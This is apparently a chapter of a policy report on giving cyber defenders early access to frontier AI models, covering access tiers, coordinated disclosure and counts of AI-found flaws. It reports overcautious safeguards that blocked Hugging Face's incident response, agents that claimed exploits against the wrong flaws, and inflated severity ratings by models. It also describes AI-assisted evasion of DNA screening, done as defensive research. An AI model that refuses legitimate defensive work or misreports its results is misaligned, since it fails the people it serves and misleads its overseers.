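Deployment times are also harder to find than model lags. Several organizations now compare open and closed models, but according to Commey, nobody has measured how long it takes to go from getting a model to having working protection, or how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute. The attackers' rate in the vendor and operator example is therefore a guess based on a related measurement, the difference between two models' release dates. Commey's own baseline uses an average of about 1.05 years, nearly twice the top of AISI's range, and he presents it as illustrative.

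### What the formula leaves out

Commey's calculation describes one representative defender, so it leaves out differences between organizations. It also leaves out leaks from defenders who get early access, and it assumes that every deployed fix works. If a fix has a 10% chance of failing, the vendor's 0.62 falls to about 0.56.

The result also doesn't account for how many defenders have access. If all 100 operators in an industry received the model and each had a 0.18 chance of being ready in time, about 18 would be ready on average. If only half received it, the head start would protect about nine on average. An attacker could then choose among the other 91, except for any that had found protection another way.

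The vendor faces more than one group of attackers. If five gangs searched independently and each needed 5.5 months on average, the quickest would find a substitute after about five weeks on average, and the vendor's chance of beating all five would fall to 0.27. In practice, several gangs may be waiting for the same open model, in which case they would catch up together and the vendor's chance would be closer to 0.62. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, so his calculation doesn't cover an event that gives everyone the capability at once, such as the publication of GLM-5.3's weights.

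The formula also treats attackers as either having a full substitute or having none. An attacker with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could do part of what Mythos Preview could, and might already have been a serious threat to a badly protected hospital, but the formula would count that attacker as having no substitute until a full equivalent appeared. Attackers may therefore be able to harm weak targets long before the measured lag has passed.

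Attackers may also react to the head start. Commey lets them choose how hard to look for a substitute, but their effort doesn't depend on the release policy or on what defenders do. A gang might wait if it expects a model to become public in six weeks, but it has more reason to bribe a vendor's employee if the delay is two years. A longer head start could then raise *s* as well as *T*, and the formula would overstate the benefit of delaying release.

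Landolt and co-authors take a different approach to release timing, which Commey describes as a bilevel Stackelberg game centered on the defender-first sequence. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the others respond. "Bilevel" means that the leader works out those responses while choosing its own move. This structure suits the question of how others will react to a release date, which Commey leaves for later work. His model adds attackers' independent routes to a substitute, the number of defenders reached and the time they need to deploy. A developer needs both kinds of analysis, because a plan that accounts for opponents' responses can still fail if a power company can't install the fix.

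## Choosing which defenders get early access and on what terms

A head start protects the organizations that get the model and the people who depend on them, so whom a developer chooses matters as much as how long it waits. Fifty large companies may keep a dangerous model away from attackers, but they maintain only part of the world's important software. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave selected defenders cyber capabilities that ordinary customers could not use, but they admitted very different numbers of defenders and set different terms.

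### Differential access

Almost a year before these programs began, in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Ee and co-authors at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a method for making this choice. Their method, differential access, is to shape who can use AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They think developers tend to ask how attackers could misuse a capability and forget to ask whether important defenders could safely adopt it. Withholding the capability from everyone is also risky, because a hostile state may steal the model or build its own, and criminals can use open models just behind the frontier. Defenders could then face a capability they had never been able to try.

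They describe three approaches, which a developer can blend:

| Approach | Capability it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest, such as what open models already offer | Everyone, with extra help for important defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium or higher risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complicated to run |
| Deny by default | Could give a criminal group the skills of a state | A select few | Most defenders go without |

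The developer starts by testing the model's cyber skills on a scale from 0 to 6, where 1 is the level of a technical person who knows little about security and 6 is that of a well-resourced state. The model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5. Next, the developer sets a goal specific enough to narrow the candidates for early access. "Fewer flaws in open-source software" leaves hundreds of candidates, while "fewer flaws in code that is already in use" points to security researchers and organizations that scan code at scale. The developer then rates the candidates, picks an approach, and works out the policies and technical controls that approach needs.

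Ee and colleagues rate defenders on criticality, meaning how much damage would follow if attackers got in, and on maturity, meaning how securely and quickly the organization could put the model to use. They put three classes first:

- **Keystone defenders** score high on both. Examples are Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
- **Low-maturity critical actors** matter as much but lack the staff or the modern equipment, as many power and water companies do.
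- **Force multipliers**, such as independent researchers and bug hunters, run nothing critical but can find flaws in software that others depend on. They are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would probably be the first to lose access if a model became much more dangerous.

A utility may gain more from an ordinary model that checks its settings than from a more capable one that can break into a browser. Ee and colleagues looked at five attacks or attack campaigns against critical infrastructure and found that misconfiguration was the main problem in all of them, although unknown or unpatched flaws also contributed to two. The attackers who shut down America's Colonial Pipeline in 2021 got in through a remote-access system that required only a password. The utility's equipment makers and security contractors have more use for the strongest model and are better able to protect it.

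### Anthropic's move from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began close to the "deny by default" end. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

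In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, some of them in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose them based on how many people an attack could affect. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, roughly a thousand times as many as it had given access.

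On 6 October Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds authorized break-in tests and building exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer systems. Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access.

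The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual bug hunter can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw, and it can enroll up to 75 people. Anthropic aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, though high demand has slowed them. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government, sets no target date, and allows up to 25 users.

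Members may work only on their own organization's systems, bug bounties and independent research, unless Anthropic separately approves a service for outside customers. They must let Anthropic keep their data so it can look for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data are forbidden in every tier.

Anthropic moved from "deny by default" to "manage access" in six months. In April, about 50 organizations could use a Mythos model for security work. By October, anyone with a paid plan, a passport and a plausible description of their security work could apply to use a newer one, with some of its safeguards still on.

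### OpenAI's Daybreak and Google's Fairwind

OpenAI now runs its Trusted Access for Cyber program under the name Daybreak. In August it split access into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The Stack reported that Blue gives security teams OpenAI's general models with safeguards adjusted for authorized defensive work. Red adds models trained specially for security, which approved organizations can use to research flaws, test exploits and stage mock attacks.

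Persona, an outside company, verifies each business that applies, and OpenAI then makes its own checks. Access to Red requires a separate decision. Individuals can apply for Blue if they are adults and protect their accounts with a physical security key. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security for everyone else, which resembles Ee and colleagues' test of criticality.

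Daybreak is much larger than Glasswing was. By 3 September it had 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organization can have several workspaces, so the number of organizations may be smaller. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, with priority for water and power companies, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Verified US government bodies pay half the commercial price for Blue and the standard price for Red.

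Google's Fairwind program has more than 650 partners, including governments, critical infrastructure operators and large technology platforms. According to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, members must restrict the models to their own security, incident-response and testing staff. Members had been using Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber when Google announced its stronger Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it to them first.

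*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the early version as free of guardrails, while BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help a cyberattack. Both can be true if the refusals are meant for ordinary users. At the start of October, Google had set no date for wide release. According to ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon*, paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive consumer plan would get access next, once the company had learned from the early users and strengthened its safeguards. Both conditions concern Google's own work, so Google could meet them while a hospital is still waiting to install its repairs.

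| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Glasswing, now part of the Cyber Verification Program | Daybreak Blue and Red | Fairwind |
| Published size | About 200 organizations in June | 2,000 organizations and workspaces in September | More than 650 partners |
| Individuals | Lowest tier only | Blue | Not among the listed partner types |
| Extra check for the most sensitive work | Review with the US government | Separate decision on Red | Members only for Argon, at first |
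| Account security | Multi-factor login and short-lived keys, with stricter rules in higher tiers | Physical security key for individuals | Phishing-resistant login |

These sizes count different things, and the programs don't offer equally capable models. Blue and Glasswing members both had early or special access in September, but Blue members mainly got fewer refusals from a general model, while Glasswing members got a model chosen for its ability to break into systems.

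### A few defenders or many

Every organization that a developer admits may protect more software, and it also gives attackers another place to steal access. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* members does so is:

Chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

| Members | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
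|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 650 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and it is probably too low for a small charity and too high for a bank. Keeping the member list short doesn't guarantee against leaks either, since the group that reached Mythos in the spring got in through one of Anthropic's vendors. But the provider can cut off hosted access, so a program with 2,000 members can tolerate some leaks if the provider detects them quickly and members aren't using the most dangerous model.

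The first few dozen defenders given early access add the most benefit, because a fix by the makers of Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs the update. Later members each protect fewer people, but often nobody else can make the changes they can. Microsoft, for example, can't add a second login step to a water company's remote-access system.

Developers can partly avoid this conflict by giving different groups different levels of access. Ee and colleagues outline a scheme in which keystone defenders get the full model with almost no safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use the model to prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not to plan an attack on a named target, and everyone else gets the ordinary version. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced similar tiers.

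Customers can also receive the model's results without being able to instruct the model. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. Other security companies were to build the model into their own tools in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, since a user who gets only a patch can't steer the model towards writing an exploit. That seems right, provided somebody checks who owns the code, because a list of flaws in another company's program is useful to an attacker even without an exploit. The method suits routine work best, since somebody investigating a break-in doesn't know in advance which questions they will need to ask.

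### When safeguards stopped a defender

Hugging Face had this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its security staff had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack. They first tried leading models on commercial services, but the analysis required sending in large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

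The staff then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days. Fortune (2026) reported that the model that had refused came from a leading US company, which Hugging Face did not name.

A filter that reads only the request will always have trouble telling an investigator from a criminal, because both may paste in exactly the same code. The provider has to know who is asking, and vetted access provides that information. Anthropic's lowest tier now explicitly covers incident response. But a company has to join before it is attacked, since even Anthropic's two-day target would have been too slow for Hugging Face. Anthropic also warns approved users that its safeguards will sometimes block permitted work.

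Hugging Face, quoted in SC Media, advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own infrastructure. This also keeps stolen passwords and attack data inside the company, whereas a hosted program may require the provider to store them. Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, so it had a reason to tell the story this way. It was also apparently using ordinary commercial access, so the case is weaker evidence against programs such as Daybreak. Its complaint is still easy to believe, and it matters for any estimate of how much hosted models will help defenders. A developer that counts on its model to protect hospitals should find out whether hospital staff can use it on the night of an attack.

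### Whether selective access favors large companies

Most of Glasswing's launch partners were among the world's richest companies. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. A vendor in the program can offer customers protection that a rival outside it cannot match, even if the rival has better engineers.

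The usual justification for choosing these companies is their reach. Microsoft's software runs on more than 1.4 billion active devices, so no number of small companies could replace it. That is a good reason to give Microsoft early access to repair Windows, but a much weaker reason to give one security vendor months of advantage over another, because several vendors could do the same job. A developer could choose the makers of widely used software itself and admit every security vendor that meets a published standard.

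Anthropic publishes the standards for its new tiers, which helps smaller firms, but early partners still have an advantage. Anthropic advises most operators of critical infrastructure that they don't need Specialized Access, yet operators already in Glasswing received it automatically.

### Whether other countries are left out

All 11 of Glasswing's launch partners are headquartered in the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the members added in June included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. OpenAI started its billion-dollar offer in the United States and planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

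Foreign defenders benefit from repairs to shared software wherever the work takes place. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Linux gets the same patch as one in Boston, but the patch doesn't fix its locally written patient database, which no American company will scan unless somebody asks. The countries with the fewest security engineers are likely to have the most software of this kind, and their defenders are likely to have the least chance of passing a vetting process that rewards certificates and audits.

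Another concern is American control over access. A foreign bank that wants Anthropic's highest tier has to pass a review in which the US government takes part. The government has gone further at least once, using an export-control directive to order the suspension of all access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was offering newer Mythos models by October, but the suspension would have shown any foreign defender relying on the earlier models that Washington could cut off access. Ee and colleagues recommend looking at an applicant's ties to hostile countries, and some political screening is hard to avoid with a tool that can be used to attack power grids. Such screening also gives allied governments a reason to want their own program or a self-hosted model in reserve.

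### Whether access helps defenders who lack staff and money

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that OpenAI's $1 billion is credit for its own products. A small water company could spend its share on a thorough list of flaws and have nobody to fix them. Ee and colleagues give several reasons energy companies in particular adopt AI slowly. Their control systems may be decades old and cut off from outside networks, cybersecurity standards require extensive documentation and strict assessments of any AI the companies add, and many companies lack staff who can set up and manage AI tools.

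OpenAI seems to have accepted the point. It has paired the credits with training and hands-on help, and started a pilot with MS-ISAC, which shares threat information and security services among American state and local bodies. After attacks on US water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities technical assistance and up to $1 million in credits. Its partners sell more than 35 products and services that contain Daybreak models, so a utility can get some of the benefit through a contractor it already pays.

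This is better than credits alone, but six months of free use won't bring forward a plant's next planned shutdown. An engineer who can find a safe temporary measure, such as closing an unnecessary connection between the office network and the machinery, might help more. So a program's dollar value is a poor measure of the protection it provides. A developer that wants to include such help in its risk estimate should count the organizations that have put a repair or temporary measure in place.

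### Who should make the choice

Private companies currently decide who gets this protection, and they answer to few people for the result. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some individual users lost access to Daybreak because of a mistake by OpenAI. OpenAI apologized and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not guarantee that they would get back in.

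In the first weeks, there may be no alternative to letting the developer choose the members. It knows what its model can do before anyone else, and a public body drawing up a list from scratch could use up most of the head start. This argument weakens once a program has run for months and has thousands of members. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best place for this work in the medium term.

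The IAPS paper by Ee and colleagues gives governments a more active role. For the most dangerous systems, a government or another trusted operator would keep the model to itself and use it to test other organizations' defenses. A water company that lacked the security and staff to run the model itself could still learn how the testers got in. Someone would still have to pay for the repairs, and a government with its own spies might keep quiet about some of the flaws it found. For less dangerous models, the paper suggests early access and financial incentives for companies that build security products for critical infrastructure.

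They also suggest that developers agree on standard terms, such as a 90-day period in which major software makers could use a new model to search their own products before others get it. Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of Mythos Preview for the general public, 63 days after the start of Glasswing, but blocked it from doing security work that could also help attackers. That would have been about four weeks too early if the 90 days applied to the whole model, but within the rule if they applied only to its cyber abilities, as long as the block held. A rival could also undercut the agreement, as OpenAI might have done with GPT-5.5, so a voluntary period would need most of the leading developers to join.

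The US government already takes part in these decisions through Anthropic's reviews, voluntary testing of models before release, and orders such as the one against Mythos 5. But defenders have no public rules they can rely on. Such rules could require a developer to publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time, give reasons for refusing or removing a member, and let someone outside the company hear appeals. After what happened to Hugging Face, the rules should probably also include an emergency route so that a company under attack can prove who it is and get help the same day.

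## Fixing weaknesses found by AI before they are made public

Defenders with early access often find flaws in software that others maintain. They have to tell the maintainer without alerting attackers, then wait while the maintainer writes a fix and users install it. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure. An AI developer that wants to count these fixes when deciding whether to release a model widely needs to know how far each flaw has got through this process.

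### From discovery to publication

Suppose a model examines a free program for viewing medical scans, which volunteers maintain and many hospitals use.

1. Discovery: the model reports that a specially made scan file might let an attacker take over the computer that opens it.
2. Confirmation: an engineer builds such a file and tries it on an isolated machine, since the model may be wrong.
3. Private report: the engineer sends the volunteers the file, an explanation and perhaps a suggested patch.
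4. Repair: the volunteers change the code and look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program.
5. Testing: they check that the change stops the attack and that ordinary scans still open.
6. Release: they publish a new version. Companies that build the program into their own products then have to release updates too.
7. Installation: each hospital tries the update and puts it on its machines.
8. Publication: the engineer publishes the technical details, so that other programmers can learn from them.

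The people who know about a flaw agree to keep it secret for a period called an embargo, and a deadline discourages the maintainer from ignoring the report. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which Anthropic aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch comes out, whichever is first. It may give a maintainer who is making progress another 14 days. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, Anthropic aims for a patch or temporary defense within seven days. Once a patch is out, it generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, to give users time to install the patch.

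### Why a patch can give the flaw away

An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch, work out what was wrong, and attack anyone who hasn't updated. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits relied on public fixes in this way, so the 45-day wait gives little protection against an attacker with a capable open model.

Outsiders can also read an open-source project's repair before its release, because the programmers often work in public. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim reported a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, which let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, an embargo was due to keep the details secret until 12 May. On 7 May a developer unaware of the embargo spotted a related weakness in a public code change and disclosed it. Kim then published early, before full patches were ready. Users could protect themselves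 by switching off parts of Linux, but that also disabled a common method of encrypting network traffic.

People also break embargoes by mistake. Phoronix's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* describes how a bug-buying program posted several unpatched Linux flaws to a public mailing list.

### When somebody else finds the flaw first

Keeping a flaw secret helps only while attackers don't know about it, and the finder can't be sure they don't. If the chance that an attacker independently finds a flaw is 0.1% a day, the chance over a 90-day embargo is about 9%. At 1% a day, it is about 60%. These rates are hypothetical, but widely available AI models should raise the real ones, since many people can now run similar searches on the same code.

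Developers already seem to be fixing some flaws found by AI before they are made public. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5 two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Contestants then withdrew five of the six Firefox entries. Several of them were most likely relying on that flaw, though they may have had other reasons. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, describes an OpenSSL flaw that another firm, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

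Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, told other developers he was tempted to assume that anyone could find a flaw that a language model had found, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Greg Dahlman replied that Linux embargoes last 14 days at most, which is too short for the details to leak through a new model's training. This answers only part of Stanley's worry, since a second researcher can find the flaw with the same model on the same day. Dahlman is more convincing about the underlying problem, which he thinks is that AI has made flaws much easier to find but not equally easy to patch.

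### The best disclosure delay

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu, models how long an embargo should last. A public body chooses the date on which it will publish a flaw, and the software's vendor, knowing that date, chooses when to release a patch. Attackers may find the flaw on their own in the meantime. Patching faster costs the vendor more, but it bears only part of the harm its customers suffer, so it typically patches later than would be best for society. An earlier publication date makes delay more costly for the vendor, so it patches sooner. But immediate publication would leave customers without a patch, so the best delay is usually longer than zero but shorter than the vendor would like.

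A simplified version shows why the vendor is slow. If it releases a patch after *τ* days, the total cost is roughly:

Cost = *K*/*τ* + *h* × *D* × *τ*²/2

*K*/*τ* is the cost of the repair work, which rises as the vendor hurries. *h* is the daily chance that attackers find the flaw, and *D* is the damage they do per day once they have it. Attackers who find it before the patch have, on average, half the period left to use it, which gives the *τ*²/2. The total is lowest when *τ* is the cube root of *K*/(*h* × *D*). A vendor that bears only an eighth of the damage will act as if *D* were an eighth as large, and so take twice as long. If the best time is 45 days, it will take 90 unless a deadline forces it to move faster.

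In this version, the best delay halves if an AI model makes attackers eight times as likely to find the flaw each day. It returns to its original length if a flood of reports also means that speeding up each repair takes eight times as much effort. A deadline helps only if whoever is fixing the flaw can work faster. A large company can move engineers to the problem, but an unpaid volunteer with 200 other reports may miss the date anyway, and publication would then help attackers.

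Commey observes that a defender head start has the same structure as giving a vendor time to patch a flaw before it is made public. Defenders need to deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute model, just as the vendor needs to patch the flaw before attackers find it. The comparison suggests that announcing the date of wide release in advance could help, since defenders who know it have a reason to hurry. It also suggests that the date will do little for a water company that can't work any faster.

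### Early results from Google and DARPA

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for software flaws, produced one of the first clear successes. In October 2024 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it the same day. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so users did not need to install a fix. In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were about to use. A month later Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws that the agent had found in open-source software.

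The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, tested whether AI systems could repair flaws as well as find them. The organizers planted flaws in real open-source programs, which the systems had to find and patch without human help. They found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organizers had not planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Maintainers had discovered and patched one of the 18 in parallel. The contest is good evidence that AI systems can write working patches, but the organizers could score a patch immediately, whereas a real maintainer has to decide whether to trust it.

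### Anthropic's scan of open-source software

Anthropic publishes the most detailed running count of software flaws found by AI. It uses Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source projects, and six outside security firms check many of the results. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 suspected flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic and the firms had reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had patched 629.

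The firms had not checked most of those reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings, and warns that these may include false alarms. It also hasn't yet reported many confirmed flaws, for lack of capacity.

In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the same counts as 1,596 reported and 97 patched.

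| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch tripled. The backlog matters for secrecy as well as repair, because more people know about a flaw once it has been reported. The backlog may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates before the November count, and Anthropic said in May that maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

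Outside checks give reasons for caution about the other figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's summary with its ledger of individual findings. The summary listed 421 patched flaws, and the ledger listed 202. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Among flaws whose severity both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which competes for attention in this field, but anyone can repeat his comparison.

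The ledger partly solves the problem of checking secret claims. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details. The code doesn't reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the details haven't been altered. A match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious.

### How many of the Glasswing partners' flaws were fixed

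Separately from this scan, the roughly 50 early members of Project Glasswing searched their own software and had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. In its update, Anthropic did not say how many of these the members had fixed, but it reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic also reported that Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but not how many Cloudflare had fixed.

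In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details. The first complaint fits the open-source scan, where maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported by then. It may not fit the partners, who can repair their own code without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and attributes their speed largely to their working on their own code. The second complaint is harder to answer. Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw, but partners could safely publish how many flaws they had found and fixed, and how many of the fixes had reached customers.

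A developer therefore can't count the 10,000 flaws as fixed, or assume that all of them were as serious as the headline implies, particularly if the partners relied on the model's own ratings. Experts checked 1,752 flaws from the open-source scan that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved that rating.

### What GPT-6 Cyber found in Linux and Firefox

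OpenAI ran its GPT-6 Cyber model on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026, before releasing the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the stages. One group of AI agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws there in 12 hours. Other agents reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines, then built 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user full control. After removing duplicates, OpenAI had 948 distinct flaws. The run cost about $1.2 million.

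People still had to check the agents' work. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of those exploits used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's researchers now review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to maintainers.

In *A thousand fewer paths to root*, OpenAI claims that its system "generated patches" for all 948 Linux kernel flaws, meaning that it wrote proposed repairs, which maintainers still have to accept. When the ten-day project ended, maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws, or about 6%, and were preparing patches for 43, so OpenAI's title was premature. Press accounts disagreed about how many flaws had been fixed. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* implied that the flaws were closed, while the article beneath it said that maintainers had patched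 61.

Some of the flaws were also known already. Besides the 61 patched flaws, people were already reporting and discussing 299 in public. Subtracting these 360 from 948 leaves 588, exactly the number that CNA described as previously unknown. The match suggests that others had independently found more than a third of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished. If so, some or all of the 61 repairs would have happened without OpenAI, and a developer shouldn't credit those repairs to GPT-6 Cyber.

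Since then OpenAI has sent maintainers hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious. According to PCQuest (2026), OpenAI has disclosed 304 critical findings, each with a proposed patch. PCQuest also notes that an attacker needs some access to a machine before using this type of flaw, so the flaws don't necessarily allow attacks straight from the internet.

Repairs to Firefox went faster. Stegmüller's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the 81 flaws GPT-6 Cyber found there, while ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Mozilla had fixed them all. ITPro's article appeared a few days after the launch, so both could be right. Mozilla has paid staff and sends updates directly to users, while the Linux kernel's maintainers can't send updates directly to most machines that run it.

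The table lists the cases. "Patched" means the maintainer accepted a repair, except in DARPA's contest, where the organizers accepted it.

| Case | Found | Confirmed | Reported | Patched | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, first batch, August 2025 | 20 | No separate count | 20 | No total at announcement | No count |
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted flaws | 54 | 54 | Not needed | 43 | Not applicable |
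| AI Cyber Challenge, real flaws | 18 | 18 | Disclosure under way | No total; 11 patches supplied | No count |
| Anthropic's open-source scan, November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 | 5,087 | 629 | No count |
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 | Over 10,000 high or critical | No total | No total | No total | No count |
| GPT-6 Cyber, Linux | 2,308 | 1,724, of which 948 gave full control | Hundreds | 61 when the project ended | No count |
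| GPT-6 Cyber, Firefox | 81 | 81 | 81 | Over 60, later reported as all | No count |

The last column, which matters most to a hospital, is empty. Anthropic warns that the patches it counts may not be widely installed. Companies that deliver their own updates could fill in part of the column by publishing the share of active copies that run the repaired version, a figure many of them already collect.

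### How much the maintainers can repair

Finding flaws no longer limits how quickly they are fixed. Several open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports, although high and critical flaws from its scan took only two weeks to patch on average. That average includes only patched flaws, so it is a poor predictor of how long the rest will take.

Linux's maintainers once fixed roughly 500 recorded flaws per release, but by version 7.2 they were fixing more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026). Many of the reports behind this work are trivial or wrong. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, estimated that AI had prompted low-priority changes in a third to a half of the 648 patches in one cycle, and wrote that his team was "completely overwhelmed." By 8 November the mood had improved a little.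 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, noted that fixes seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which he called lovely "if true."

AI companies can reduce the load on maintainers by sending fewer and better reports. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes paying for security engineers to review findings before maintainers see them and to help write the patches. The security firm Trail of Bits assigned its whole research organization to the effort and worked on 19 projects. Anthropic promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Both approaches make sense, but they move part of the backlog from maintainers to the companies' reviewers, who are also scarce.

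The US government announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026. A clearinghouse can help by matching reports of the same flaw from different finders, so that a maintainer gets one report instead of five, and by putting the most urgent reports first. It can also become a target, since a central list of unpatched flaws would be very valuable to a thief or a spy. A developer should give Gold Eagle credit only for repairs that people can trace to it, because the announcement alone doesn't protect any computers.

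### A repair to DNA screening

Researchers have used a similar process in biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his co-authors tested whether AI could get around this software. They used AI design tools to rewrite the sequences of harmful proteins so that they looked different but the proteins might still work, then ran the results through four screening programs. They did this entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins.

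The screening programs varied widely, and one missed more than three quarters of the redesigned sequences. Before publishing, the researchers told the companies and government bodies that needed to know, and worked with the software makers on patches. They published in *Science* in October 2025, after the makers had distributed the patches. On average, the updated programs caught 97% of the sequences judged most likely to keep working. This figure and the earlier one cover different sets of sequences, so the difference between them does not measure the improvement.

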